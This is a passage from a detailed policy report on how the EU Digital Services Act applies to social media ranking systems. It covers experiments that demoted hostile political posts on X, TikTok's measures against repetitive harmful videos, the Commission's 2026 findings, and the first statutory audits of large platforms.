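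| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. The researchers equate the size of the change in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, but this comparison does not indicate how long the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in responses given in the feed. In the final survey, which asked how often people had felt these emotions over the previous week, the groups did not differ significantly.

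The two experiments had surprisingly similar effects on warmth, given how unequal the treatments were. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would normally have been flagged. The first treatment removed roughly 15 of those, while the second added about four. The added posts were among the most hostile available, which may explain the similarity. It could also be a coincidence, since the intervals are wide enough for one true effect to be several times the other.

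Those wide intervals also make the size of the effect uncertain. Based on a 70-person pilot, the team planned the first experiment to have a 95% chance of detecting a 2-degree change. But the final interval implies a standard error of about 1 degree, so a true 2-degree effect would have only about a 50% chance of reaching statistical significance. Studies with so little power tend to overestimate the effects they detect. The effect is probably real, since two separate samples moved in the predicted directions, but it could easily be 1 degree rather than 2.

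The findings on engagement changed between versions. In the preprint, the researchers found no significant difference in time spent, sessions, likes or reposts. In the *Science* version, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, people in the reduced-exposure group spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with what they saw. A platform would care about the lost time, and it also affects how to interpret the extra warmth. On Jia and colleagues' mock site, the people who saw no feed were the least hostile, so some of the benefit on X may have come from using it less.

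### How far the result supports the effect claim

Random assignment and a survey outcome make this the right kind of evidence for the effect claim, but it is harder to know which feature of the posts mattered. About a third of political posts were flagged, so demoting them also left less politics in the feed. If the posts that replaced them resembled the rest of the feed, the political share would have fallen from 32% to about 25%. The study cannot separate the effect of less hostility from the effect of less politics because it had no group in which the server demoted the same number of political posts regardless of hostility.

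In an exploratory analysis, people whose feeds contained more partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship or biased evaluation of facts tended to end up colder towards the other party. There was no similarly clear association for support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates or violence. This fits the earlier evidence that the score mostly measures hostility between parties, though the analysis is correlational and some of the factors may have been too rare to show an effect.

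Warmth towards the other party is only one part of what the DSA covers under civic discourse and electoral processes. The final survey also measured support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and partisan violence, and the study's public data files (2025) include the answers. The main finding concerns only warmth, so a platform shouldn't present it as evidence that a harm score makes people more committed to democracy.

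The participants were an unusual group. Of the 5,626 people who began the screening task, 22% finished the study, and many of the others dropped out because they were on a phone or an unsupported browser. Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* reports that the tool still works only in browsers and that adapting it to apps would be technically harder. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025) that the causal mechanism is convincing. But he warns against generalising about its size, because the study took place at the most heated stage of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

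The treatment lasted one week, and the last survey came a day later. The effect could fade as people get used to the new feed, or it could build up.

### Why the experiment cannot test the deployment claim

The experiment reveals almost nothing about whether X uses its own harm score. The extension receives X's ranked list but not the calculation behind it, so it cannot show whether a hostile post ranks fourth because X promoted it or despite a penalty.

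The experiment measured how the researchers' own reordering affects people, but its results could not show which ranking objective X was using. If X had quietly added a harm score in June 2024, the extension would have received fewer hostile posts and demoted the ones that remained, and the measured effect would probably have been somewhat smaller. If X had announced a harm score but never switched it on, the results would have been exactly the same as those the experiment produced.

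The control groups' records are more useful here because they show what X actually served. About 10.6% of the posts participants viewed in the first three days were flagged. If X later announced a harm score and a repeat of the study still found 10.6%, the Commission would have good reason to ask questions. A fall would be harder to interpret, since political hostility could also decline because an election had ended.

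Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the method makes external audits possible, including by public administrations. Auditors can use it to examine the likely consequences of a different ranking, but they would still need X's model internals to audit the ranking it has in place.

### A longer test on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on a much larger scale. Two members of the earlier team are co-authors, so the study is not a fully independent replication. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Most of the alternatives promoted or added constructive posts instead of only demoting hostile ones.

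Across the five rankings, an index of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees found on X and suggest that the research may be producing replicable results. However, the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 came from people cooling towards their own. The longer study therefore found a smaller rise in warmth towards the other party.

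The ranking most like a harm score promoted constructive posts and demoted insults, identity attacks and moral outrage. It reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect, although the difference between these two rankings could be due to chance. Adding news from credible and politically varied sources reduced the index by about as much, 0.044 standard deviations. It would therefore be fair to ask a platform that chose a harm score why it had not chosen a less restrictive option.

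In the longer study, people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly under the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. Support for partisan violence did not change detectably. Average time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, in contrast to the fall reported from the earlier experiment, so the effect on time spent may depend on what a platform shows in place of the demoted posts.

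Six months is long enough to reduce the concern that the effect is a brief reaction to a new feed. The final survey took place while the extension was still running, so it doesn't show whether the effect outlasts the treatment. This limitation matters less for a platform that intends to keep using its harm score.

### What a platform could provide

A platform can run a better version of this experiment than any outsider can. It could switch off the harm score for a random group of users, known as a holdout, and survey them and a random sample of other users before and after the change. The test could include phone users, cover every EU country and use the λ in force. Unlike the second experiment on X, it would not make anyone's feed more hostile than it was before the harm score was introduced.

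Platforms already use holdouts to measure activity, so they would mainly need to add the survey. Facebook has taken part in research that combined the two. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers recruited 23,377 American users, showed the treatment group less content from politically like-minded sources for three months in 2020, and surveyed participants up to five times. They found no effect on polarisation. Quattrociocchi's explanation is that changing the political mix of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect.

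A holdout would need to be large, because a platform is unlikely to cut hostile posts by 91%. The following estimates give the number of people who would have to complete both surveys for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They assume that the two groups are the same size and that answers vary as much as they did in the reduced-exposure experiment.

| True change in warmth | People needed |
|---|---|
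| 2 degrees | 1,400 |
| 1 degree | 5,700 |
| 0.5 degrees | 23,000 |
| 0.2 degrees | 140,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Many would also drop out. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. At that rate, a platform would need about 100,000 people in the first survey to detect a change of half a degree. Surveying that many people would be very expensive for a university, but they would be only about 0.2% of the users of the smallest VLOP.

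The Commission could reasonably ask for the registered plan, the record of who was in each group and the anonymised answers to every question. The plan matters even more in Europe than in the United States, because European voters have several other parties to rate, and a company that could choose which party to report after seeing the results would have several chances to find a favourable one. The Commission would also need logs showing that the treatment group had the same ranking as the public. Otherwise a company could test its harm score at a λ of 0.5 and launch it at 0.1.

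A third group, whose feeds demote the same number of political posts regardless of harm score, would show whether the score itself makes a difference. If that group became just as warm towards other parties, the platform would have little justification for singling out the posts its model classifies as hostile.

Even a well-run holdout can miss effects that spread between users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, McCrosky, Stalinski and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts from people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and found that what those people wrote became less toxic. On a live platform, users in the holdout would read some of the less toxic posts written by users outside it. Both groups might then become less hostile, and the difference between them would understate the benefit of the harm score.

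Randomising whole regions instead of individuals would capture more of this, but there are far fewer regions than users, and a local election or scandal could distort the comparison. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) recommends combining experiments with observational studies, drawing on fields such as epidemiology and climate science that face similar problems. For a harm score, that could mean holding out individual users and also comparing hostile posts across the platform before and after the score's launch.

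## TikTok's risk assessment and its measure against repeated harmful content

A platform that had run an experiment on its harm score would report the results in its yearly risk assessment. No VLOP seems to have reported on a score for political hostility, but TikTok's 2025 assessment describes a closely related ranking measure, which limits how often the feed repeats certain kinds of lawful video. The Commission has since examined whether this measure works.

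### What Articles 34 and 35 ask for

Article 34 of the DSA sorts systemic risks into four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, electoral processes and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

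A VLOP must assess how severe and how probable each risk is, and how its own systems contribute to it. Recommender systems come first on the Act's list of factors to examine, ahead of content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices. The platform must therefore consider whether its ranking makes a harm worse, even when the harm starts with users. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years in case the Commission asks for them.

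Article 35 requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, and tailored to the specific risks the platform has identified. A harm score would fail these requirements if it had no effect on users or if it demoted far more speech than necessary. But the Act gives no figure for how much a measure must reduce a risk.

People with very different sympathies complain about this vagueness. The law firm Slaughter and May argues that companies should be able to know with reasonable certainty how to comply, and points out that the Act mentions addictive design only in its recitals, which have no formal legal force. Dittmer (2026), a campaigner at Amnesty International, wants much tougher enforcement and objects in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that regulators have to prove non-compliance without having set clear standards first.

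### How a feed can spread out similar videos

TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for repeated videos on a theme that its rules allow but that may harm people who see it often. In its risk assessment, TikTok accepts that recommendations based on a user's interests and past engagement can narrow what that user sees, and that the repetition can affect well-being. As Isola explains, TikTok's main countermeasure is a set of dispersion models meant to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos on such a theme.

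The models differ from a harm score, which gives a post the same number whoever sees it, because whether to disperse a video depends on what the user has already watched. A video about loneliness may be harmless or even comforting on its own, but may not be if it is the fifteenth such video the user has seen that evening.

TikTok has not published the calculation, but an invented version shows why its settings matter. Suppose the feed ranks each video on a sensitive theme by

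R = E − μn

where E is predicted engagement, n is the number of videos on that theme among the last 20 the user saw, and μ (mu) is the penalty for each. Take a user for whom sad videos have an E of 0.9 and the best alternatives have an E of 0.55. If μ is 0.02, the feed keeps choosing sad videos until they make up 18 of the last 20. If μ is 0.1, it stops at four. The platform could truthfully say in both cases that it uses a dispersion model.

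This design also weakens protection when a user loses interest in everything else, which is when they need it most. If the E of the alternatives falls to 0.35, the stronger penalty allows six sad videos in 20 instead of four. A fixed limit would not have this weakness. An outsider would therefore need to know both the type of rule and its settings to assess the measure.

Isola found only one statement about the settings, that TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". The assessment does not disclose how much repetition the company tolerates. Because the company has not stated its rule, a reader can't check whether the live feed follows it.

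### The evidence behind the "Medium" rating

TikTok places Concentrated Content in a broader category called "Online Engagement Risks" and gives the whole category one set of ratings.

| Rating | TikTok's assessment |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Inherent risk, before any measures | Medium-High |
| Residual risk, after TikTok's measures | Medium |

The category also covers extended use, social comparison and, for minors, dangerous challenges and contact with other users. A single rating can't show which of these problems improved. If TikTok got better at removing dangerous challenges while dispersion had no effect, the overall risk rating could still fall from Medium-High to Medium.

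Isola mainly criticises the evidence for that fall. TikTok supports the Medium rating with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion applies to videos that do not break the rules. If TikTok switched off its dispersion models and the same people uploaded the same videos, the removal figures would not change. The figures are also hard to interpret, because a rise in removals can mean better detection or more harmful uploads.

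*Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes an internal TikTok document reviewing the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2022. Nasca had viewed more than 7,500 videos in the preceding two weeks. About 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggle, and 10% broke the rules on normalising suicide or self-harm. If all the rule-breaking videos were also sad ones, 63% of the total had those themes without breaking those rules, and with less overlap the share would be higher. One extreme case can't show how common such feeds are, but removing every video that broke those rules would still have left most of the sad videos in this one.

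TikTok had deliberately left Nasca's account without its protection against repeated harmful content. According to *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026), TikTok began a test in 2021 that withheld this new protection from 10% of American users, about 15 million people, to find out whether the protection reduced the time people spent on the app. New York's attorney general has added the test to a lawsuit against the company. TikTok confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some users with the original version of the app, but denied that this makes the app less safe for them.

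The feature may have differed from the dispersion models of 2025. Still, TikTok had, in effect, a very large holdout, and it could have compared the same two groups to see whether the feature reduced repeated exposure. The case also shows an ethical problem with holdouts. Withholding a measure from teenagers is hard to justify once a company has good reason to think it protects them, especially when the company is mainly measuring time spent.

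Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compared TikTok's and Meta's DSA risk assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits, and found that the assessments largely omitted the detailed data in the lawsuits. Companies have some reason to omit such data, since regulators can use a frank assessment against them. The Commission said that TikTok had identified some of the problems itself but had not properly analysed them.

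### What the Commission found in November 2026

The European Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November concern mental health and body image, not politics. The Commission faults both TikTok's assessment of "rabbit holes", in which the feed leads users from one video to many similar ones, and its measures against them.

The Commission said in its press release, which Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes at length, that TikTok's dispersion measures "do not sufficiently reduce how often similar content is recommended". That frequency is the right outcome to examine, and the removal figures could not measure it. The Commission also found that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their choice to see less of something.

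Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports some details officials gave of how they reached these conclusions. They obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and studied roughly 20,000 videos together with mental health professionals and system-design specialists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

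That is plausible here, because if a test account keeps receiving videos on the same theme, dispersion isn't working well enough for that account, whatever the code contains. But such a test can't identify the cause. The models might fail to recognise the theme, the penalty might be too small, or predicted viewing time might outweigh it. Like other behavioural audits, the test also couldn't confirm that a platform uses a harm score at a stated λ.

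The Commission has not disclosed its testing methods. Officials say that doing so would help platforms game the tests. The Commission also has not said publicly how much repetition would be acceptable. Outsiders therefore do not know how much TikTok tolerates or how much the Commission would.

The Commission wants TikTok to do more than adjust its dispersion models. It suggests that TikTok rely more on preferences users state explicitly, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. In the earlier formula, this would change E itself rather than increase the penalty. A platform that offers a harm score for political posts might likewise be asked why it subtracts a penalty for hostility from a ranking objective that rewards hostility.

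A TikTok spokesperson rejected the findings, calling the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying they distorted how the platform works. The company can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and Dittmer wrote on 16 November that its formal response was still due. No one has yet established that TikTok broke the law. The Commission must also consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, before it can adopt a final decision.

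### Elections and civic discourse

Risk assessments are less useful on democratic harms. An earlier TikTok assessment had eight pages on elections and civic discourse, according to the digital rights group EFF. Reich and Calabrese (2025), in *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures*, studied the first round of assessments by several large platforms, including TikTok, and found that the platforms largely overlooked incivility, polarisation and the hidden demotion of political content. *From First to Second Iteration*, a report by the civil liberties and democracy campaign groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress on civic discourse and elections in the next round, published in November 2025.

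So hostility between parties, which the Stanford score mostly measures, hardly appears as a risk in these documents. This matters legally because Article 35 ties each measure to a risk that the platform has identified. To get credit for a harm score, a platform would first have to describe hostility as a risk of its service and explain how its ranking contributes to it.

The Commission's election guidelines, published in March 2024, are the most detailed official advice on this category of risk. They recommend that platforms set up a dedicated team before an election, direct users to official voting information, label political advertising and AI-generated content, and review afterwards how well these measures worked. For recommender systems, they recommend giving users meaningful control over their feeds and using clear and transparent methods to make election disinformation less prominent.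 Examples of content to make less prominent include posts that fact-checkers have found to be false and posts from accounts that repeatedly spread disinformation.

The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that ignores them should be ready to show that its own measures work equally well. They offer only limited support for a harm score like Stanford's. They favour regular assessment of how recommender systems affect elections, and a platform could present its score as part of that. But their examples of demotion concern false or deceptive material, and a post can insult the other party without making a false statement.

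In December 2024 the Commission opened separate formal proceedings against TikTok over Romania's presidential election. As EFF explains, the purpose was to examine whether TikTok had managed the risk that coordinated or automated accounts would manipulate its recommender system, as well as its policies on political advertising. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, had unexpectedly won the first round in November. Civil society groups accused TikTok of amplifying content in his favour, and declassified intelligence documents contained allegations of cyberattacks and influence operations. Romania's constitutional court annulled the result.

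A harm score would probably not have helped much with that problem. A cheerful video praising a candidate would score low for hostility even if thousands of fake accounts were promoting it. Article 34 puts coordinated manipulation and hostile debate in the same category, but a measure against one may be useless against the other.

The Commission said in December 2025 that the election investigation was continuing (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency*). By 6 November 2026, it had issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok that year, on addictive design, the protection of minors and rabbit holes, none of which concerned elections. The Commission's first detailed judgement of a ranking measure is therefore about mental health, and it isn't clear how far the same reasoning would apply to political speech.

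### Demoting lawful political posts

Freedom of expression is the main difficulty in extending this measure to political posts. Dispersing videos about weight loss also restricts expression, but European law protects political speech particularly strongly. The European Court of Human Rights has held since 1976 that freedom of expression covers ideas that offend, shock or disturb. Under Article 34, a score that demotes angry posts about a government could reduce the risk to civic discourse but increase the risk to fundamental rights.

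Defenders of demotion can reply that any feed has to place some posts above others. A feed ranked by engagement already pushes down calm posts that draw few replies, and the people who write them have no more say in this than people who write hostile posts. A demoted post also stays online, where followers can find it and others can link to it. On this view, freedom of expression does not include a right to have a company recommend what one says to strangers.

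Hostility can silence people. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* notes that platforms collectively reported that abuse and harassment had made social media unwelcoming to people who wanted to express their views, and that X's assessment included self-censorship by users who had experienced it. If demoting abuse brings those people back, total speech might increase. This is a good argument for demoting threats and attacks on individuals, but a weaker one for demoting a furious post about a party's health policy, which is unlikely to frighten anyone off the platform.

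Critics can answer that being able to find a post matters little if almost nobody looks for it. On TikTok, where people mostly watch what the "For You" feed recommends, a large enough ranking penalty has nearly the same effect as removal. The penalty is also harder to challenge, since the person who posted may never learn why a post reached 200 people instead of 20,000. The platform's freedom to arrange its own feed is a less convincing defence when the Commission has asked for the change and can impose a fine.

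A harm score's errors are a further problem. The table shows the results for a million political posts if the score catches 90% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| Share of posts that are hostile | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 85% |

The rarer the harm, the larger the share of demoted posts that are harmless. This is a problem for a score of anti-democratic attitudes, because the attitudes that would best justify restricting speech, such as support for undemocratic practices, were among the rarest in the Stanford sample. The score may also flag one party more often than another, which would be highly contentious. *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) describes growing tension over the Act between EU regulators and American platforms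 even before any dispute of this kind.

It matters whether a milder measure would work as well as demoting every hostile post. One option, based on TikTok's approach, is to limit how many hostile posts appear close together, so that users still see some of them but not an unbroken run. Another, closer to what the Commission wants from TikTok, is to ask users whether they want less hostility and follow their answer. Both would restrict speech less than demoting every hostile post. But the experiment on X removed most of the flagged posts from view, so it can't show that spacing them out would reduce hostility. The most hostile users might also be the least likely to choose a calmer feed.

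Under the Act, platforms are supposed to weigh these considerations, and according to its recitals they should give particular thought to freedom of expression when they choose a measure. TikTok's assessment provides little evidence of how the company did so. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) reports that TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as Medium without giving any substantive information on how it arrived at the rating. The assessment has no separate section on fundamental rights, and ECNL found it hard to tell which rights were affected and how. The assessment doesn't show whether TikTok considered how dispersion affects people who make videos about depression to help others.

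### What an outsider would need to see

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that platforms use no common metrics or methods and report little data. Four disclosures would make a large difference for a harm score.

| Disclosure | What it should contain | What an outsider could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The written rules for rating a post, with examples from each country | Whether the score targets hostility, falsehood or merely strong emotion |
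| Error rates | Missed and wrongly flagged posts, by language and party, with the size of each test sample | How much legitimate speech the score demotes, and whose |
| Weight | λ, the scales of E and H, any limits or exceptions, and the dates of changes | Whether the score is large enough to change the order of posts |
| Exposure before and after | How many high-scoring posts users saw, measured with the same model both times | Whether the feed changed after the launch |

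The risk that people will evade the score is a reasonable argument for withholding the model itself, because authors could test different wordings against it until one passed. It is a much weaker argument for withholding λ, because an author who wants to avoid a penalty will try to get a low score whether λ is 0.1 or 0.5. Any details that TikTok cut from its public version would still reach regulators, and its auditor, KPMG, could ask for the data behind them.

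Besides average exposure, a platform should report the figures for its most exposed users, separately for minors and for each country. Suppose that 98 of 100 users see hostile posts 1% of the time and the other two see them 80% of the time, which gives an average of about 2.6%. If the score removes every hostile post from the first 98 feeds and none from the other two, the average falls by more than a third, to 1.6%, but the two most exposed users see as many hostile posts as before.

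The platform would still need a holdout group to show that the score caused the change, and TikTok's American test shows that a company can maintain one on a very large scale. The ethical objection to a holdout group is weaker for political hostility among adults than it was for teenagers and videos about suicide.

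## The annual audits by EY, KPMG, Deloitte and FTI

In its first audit report on TikTok, published in late 2024, KPMG gave no conclusion on whether the company had assessed its systemic risks properly or responded to them effectively, because the Commission was already investigating those questions. EY, which audits Facebook and Instagram, withheld its conclusions for the same reason.

The statutory audit matters for a harm score because it is the DSA's only yearly check by an outsider who has the right to inspect model internals. Most auditors used that right cautiously in the first round.

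### The rules, from hiring the auditor to the conclusion

Article 37 of the DSA sets out the basic duties, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives the details. The platform chooses the auditor, pays it, and must check that it is independent and has expertise in risk management and algorithms. An auditor may not sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, and its fee may not depend on the result. A firm that already audits the platform's accounts can qualify. An accounting firm without machine-learning experts can subcontract them, or the platform can hire additional firms that have them.

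Under Article 5 of the regulation, before the audit starts the platform must describe its internal controls (the checks it runs on its own compliance), hand over all past and present measurements, and explain its algorithms and how they interact. During the audit, it must give the auditor access to all necessary data, including personal data, and to its computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises. It may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

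The auditor then writes the audit criteria, the standards for judging compliance. Under Article 10, it must base them on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor itself. For example, Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* cites EY's report, which shows that Facebook defines "timely" handling of a user's complaint as 72 hours. The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the size of error that would affect its conclusion.

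The rules on testing are weaker than the rules on access. Auditors must test the platform's internal controls and analyse its algorithms, which can mean reading documents, code and logs. But a test of the algorithm, such as an experiment or a measurement of its output, is required only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or decides it is necessary. Doubts can come from the auditor's scepticism, from Commission guidance or from events such as a crisis. The regulation's recitals call for tests whenever an auditor examines an algorithm, and suggest reproducing the platform's accuracy figures or trying to trick the live system. But recitals are not binding, so an auditor who has no doubts can stop at the documents, code and logs.

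Articles 13 and 14 apply these rules to risk assessments and mitigation measures. A harm score would count as a mitigation measure. Under Article 14, the auditor must analyse whether a measure is reasonable, proportionate and effective, partly by comparing how the platform addressed the risk before and after introducing the measure. This is the closest the audit rules come to requiring a test of the effect claim.

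For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- positive, if the platform complied
- positive with comments, if it complied but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends minor improvements
- negative, if it did not comply

Each conclusion needs reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence. An auditor who cannot reach that level must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. In the first round, every service except Wikipedia had at least one, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore much more informative than the overall opinion.

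### Duties under investigation

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 first-round audits. FTI Consulting audited X, and its findings appear in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). The table compares five of the audits.

| Platform and auditor | Conclusions on risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35) | Work on recommender systems |
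|---|---|---|
| YouTube, EY | Positive, some with comments | Inspected code; compared recommendations with profiling on and off |
| Facebook, EY | None on the main duties | Checked that users could find and change the feed option |
| TikTok, KPMG | None on the main duties | Could not assess every change during the year |
| LinkedIn, Deloitte | No negative conclusions | Gave no opinion on how the algorithms work |
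| X, FTI | Negative on Articles 34(2) and 35(1) | Found the risk assessment of recommender systems not rigorous enough |

EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. The auditors argued that they could not be confident the platforms complied, because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. The European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms, recommends this approach for many duties under investigation. Albert suspects that the firms also worry about liability if a Commission decision later contradicts a positive conclusion.

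Holznagel replies that Article 37 has no exception for duties under investigation. Confidentiality is no excuse either, since platforms can cut sensitive passages from the public version. EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully with the audit.

The regulation gives the auditors some support, since it allows for cases where an auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance. But reasonable assurance does not have to be absolute, and someone else could always hold contrary evidence. FTI also showed that an auditor could reach conclusions during an investigation when it found X in breach of its systemic risk duties, even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023.

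Under the industry's approach, auditors give no conclusion when the Commission has opened an investigation. If they treated a harm score the same way, they would withhold their conclusions when the public most needed them, because the Commission is most likely to investigate a platform's political ranking when it has reason to distrust the platform. Holznagel argues that opening an investigation should count as grounds for reasonable doubt, which would oblige the auditor to test the algorithm.

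### Who decides what compliance means

EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) makes Google's management responsible for interpreting the law and developing benchmarks. It adds that professional standards prohibit auditors from developing their own criteria. This is sensible, because an auditor who both wrote and applied the standard would be giving a personal opinion, and two auditors might hold the same platform to different rules.

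For each duty, EY could accept Google's interpretation as the benchmark, accept it and recommend improvements, or find it insufficient. However, Holznagel found no case in EY's report on Facebook where EY explained why Meta's interpretation was inadequate. The criteria in that report mostly repeated the text of the Act, with Meta's definitions added where they existed. For YouTube, too, EY's main criterion for Article 35 repeated the Act's requirement that measures be "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

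The regulation is ambiguous about how much freedom auditors have. Article 10 bases the audit criteria on the platform's benchmarks, and a recital suggests that an auditor who finds a platform compliant by its own benchmarks, but has remarks on them, should choose "positive with comments". Holznagel reads this as allowing auditors to use the platform's metrics, but not its interpretation of the law. Otherwise the auditor would check whether the platform had complied with its own version of the Act. This seems the better reading, at least for mitigation, because the test under Article 14 is whether a measure is effective, and a platform cannot make a measure effective by defining it as effective.

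How a platform defines the "main parameters" that Article 27 requires it to disclose matters for a harm score. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared platforms' definitions. TikTok's was "broad categories of signals", which would not oblige a platform to disclose λ. Snap's was the primary factors that determine the output, and YouTube and X offered none. FTI was stricter with X, finding that its terms did not adequately explain the parameters and recommending that it give specific details of the criteria and their relative importance.

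### How far the auditors looked inside

EY examined the model documentation and code for "a recommender system" at YouTube and found that the main parameters matched Google's public description. It checked that the system had not changed significantly during the year and that staff monitored its performance. It also compared recommendations before and after switching off profiling, and concluded that the non-profiling feed worked. Chapman considers this the most robust check of outcomes in the first round.

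However, EY gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that it had examined only some aspects of some algorithms, that algorithms may not always work as intended, and that they may reproduce the biases of the people who program them. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar disclaimers. Holznagel calls this a white flag, and argues that the possibility of errors and bias is a reason to test an algorithm rather than to avoid giving an opinion on it.

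EY's position is more defensible than it first appears. Checking that a public description matches the code is a much smaller task than certifying everything the code does, and EY warns readers in its disclaimer not to confuse the two. But Articles 34 and 35 concern how recommender systems affect people, and an auditor can hardly judge whether a platform has reduced a risk from its ranking without forming some opinion on how the ranking works.

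An auditor can give a positive conclusion without examining whether a platform's measures reduce risk, as EY did for YouTube on Article 35. When the audit period ended in May 2024, YouTube had not finished validating any of the new or improved measures that followed its first risk assessment. EY therefore marked two of its three criteria as not applicable, including the one on effectiveness, and examined only YouTube's procedures for choosing and monitoring measures.

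EY's criticism of YouTube's risk assessment was milder than FTI's criticism of X. EY recommended that YouTube record enough of its reasoning for an auditor to repeat the risk ratings. FTI found X's mitigations ineffective, partly because X did not measure how well its controls worked and had not adapted the mitigations to its algorithms. FTI recommended a full risk assessment for each recommender system.

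FTI was the toughest of the auditors, but its audit of X also had weaknesses. X's claims of commercial or legal privilege limited the evidence in some areas. When assessing regulators' access to data, FTI cut back its planned tests because the experts it needed were unavailable. It still reached a positive conclusion there. No regulator had yet requested data, so FTI relied largely on X's written assurance that it would answer requests.

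*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and finds large differences in how auditors checked the same duty. To check whether users could change their recommendations, EY compared YouTube's output before and after a change, whereas for Facebook it checked that the option existed and was easy to reach. Holznagel points out that EY did not criticise Facebook for failing to remember a user's choice of the non-profiling feed, an issue a court later ruled on.

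KPMG acknowledged that it could not determine whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the year, because it lacked the evidence to assess all the changes to the recommender systems. Solarova and colleagues found that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted such limits, while EY reached positive conclusions despite similar difficulties. A platform's results may therefore depend partly on how candid its auditor is. The study used only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe the tests in more detail.

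### What changed in the second and third rounds

Most platforms published their second audit reports in late November and early December 2025. The following figures from Compact show the share of each conclusion across all platforms and duties.

| Conclusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Some of this is probably progress. But the shares add up to 100% in both years, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. A platform's figures can therefore improve when a duty goes from a negative conclusion to no conclusion.

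X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO gave no conclusions on the duties that the Commission was investigating. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU rules require it after a number of years. But of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Albert asks whether a platform can now replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one.

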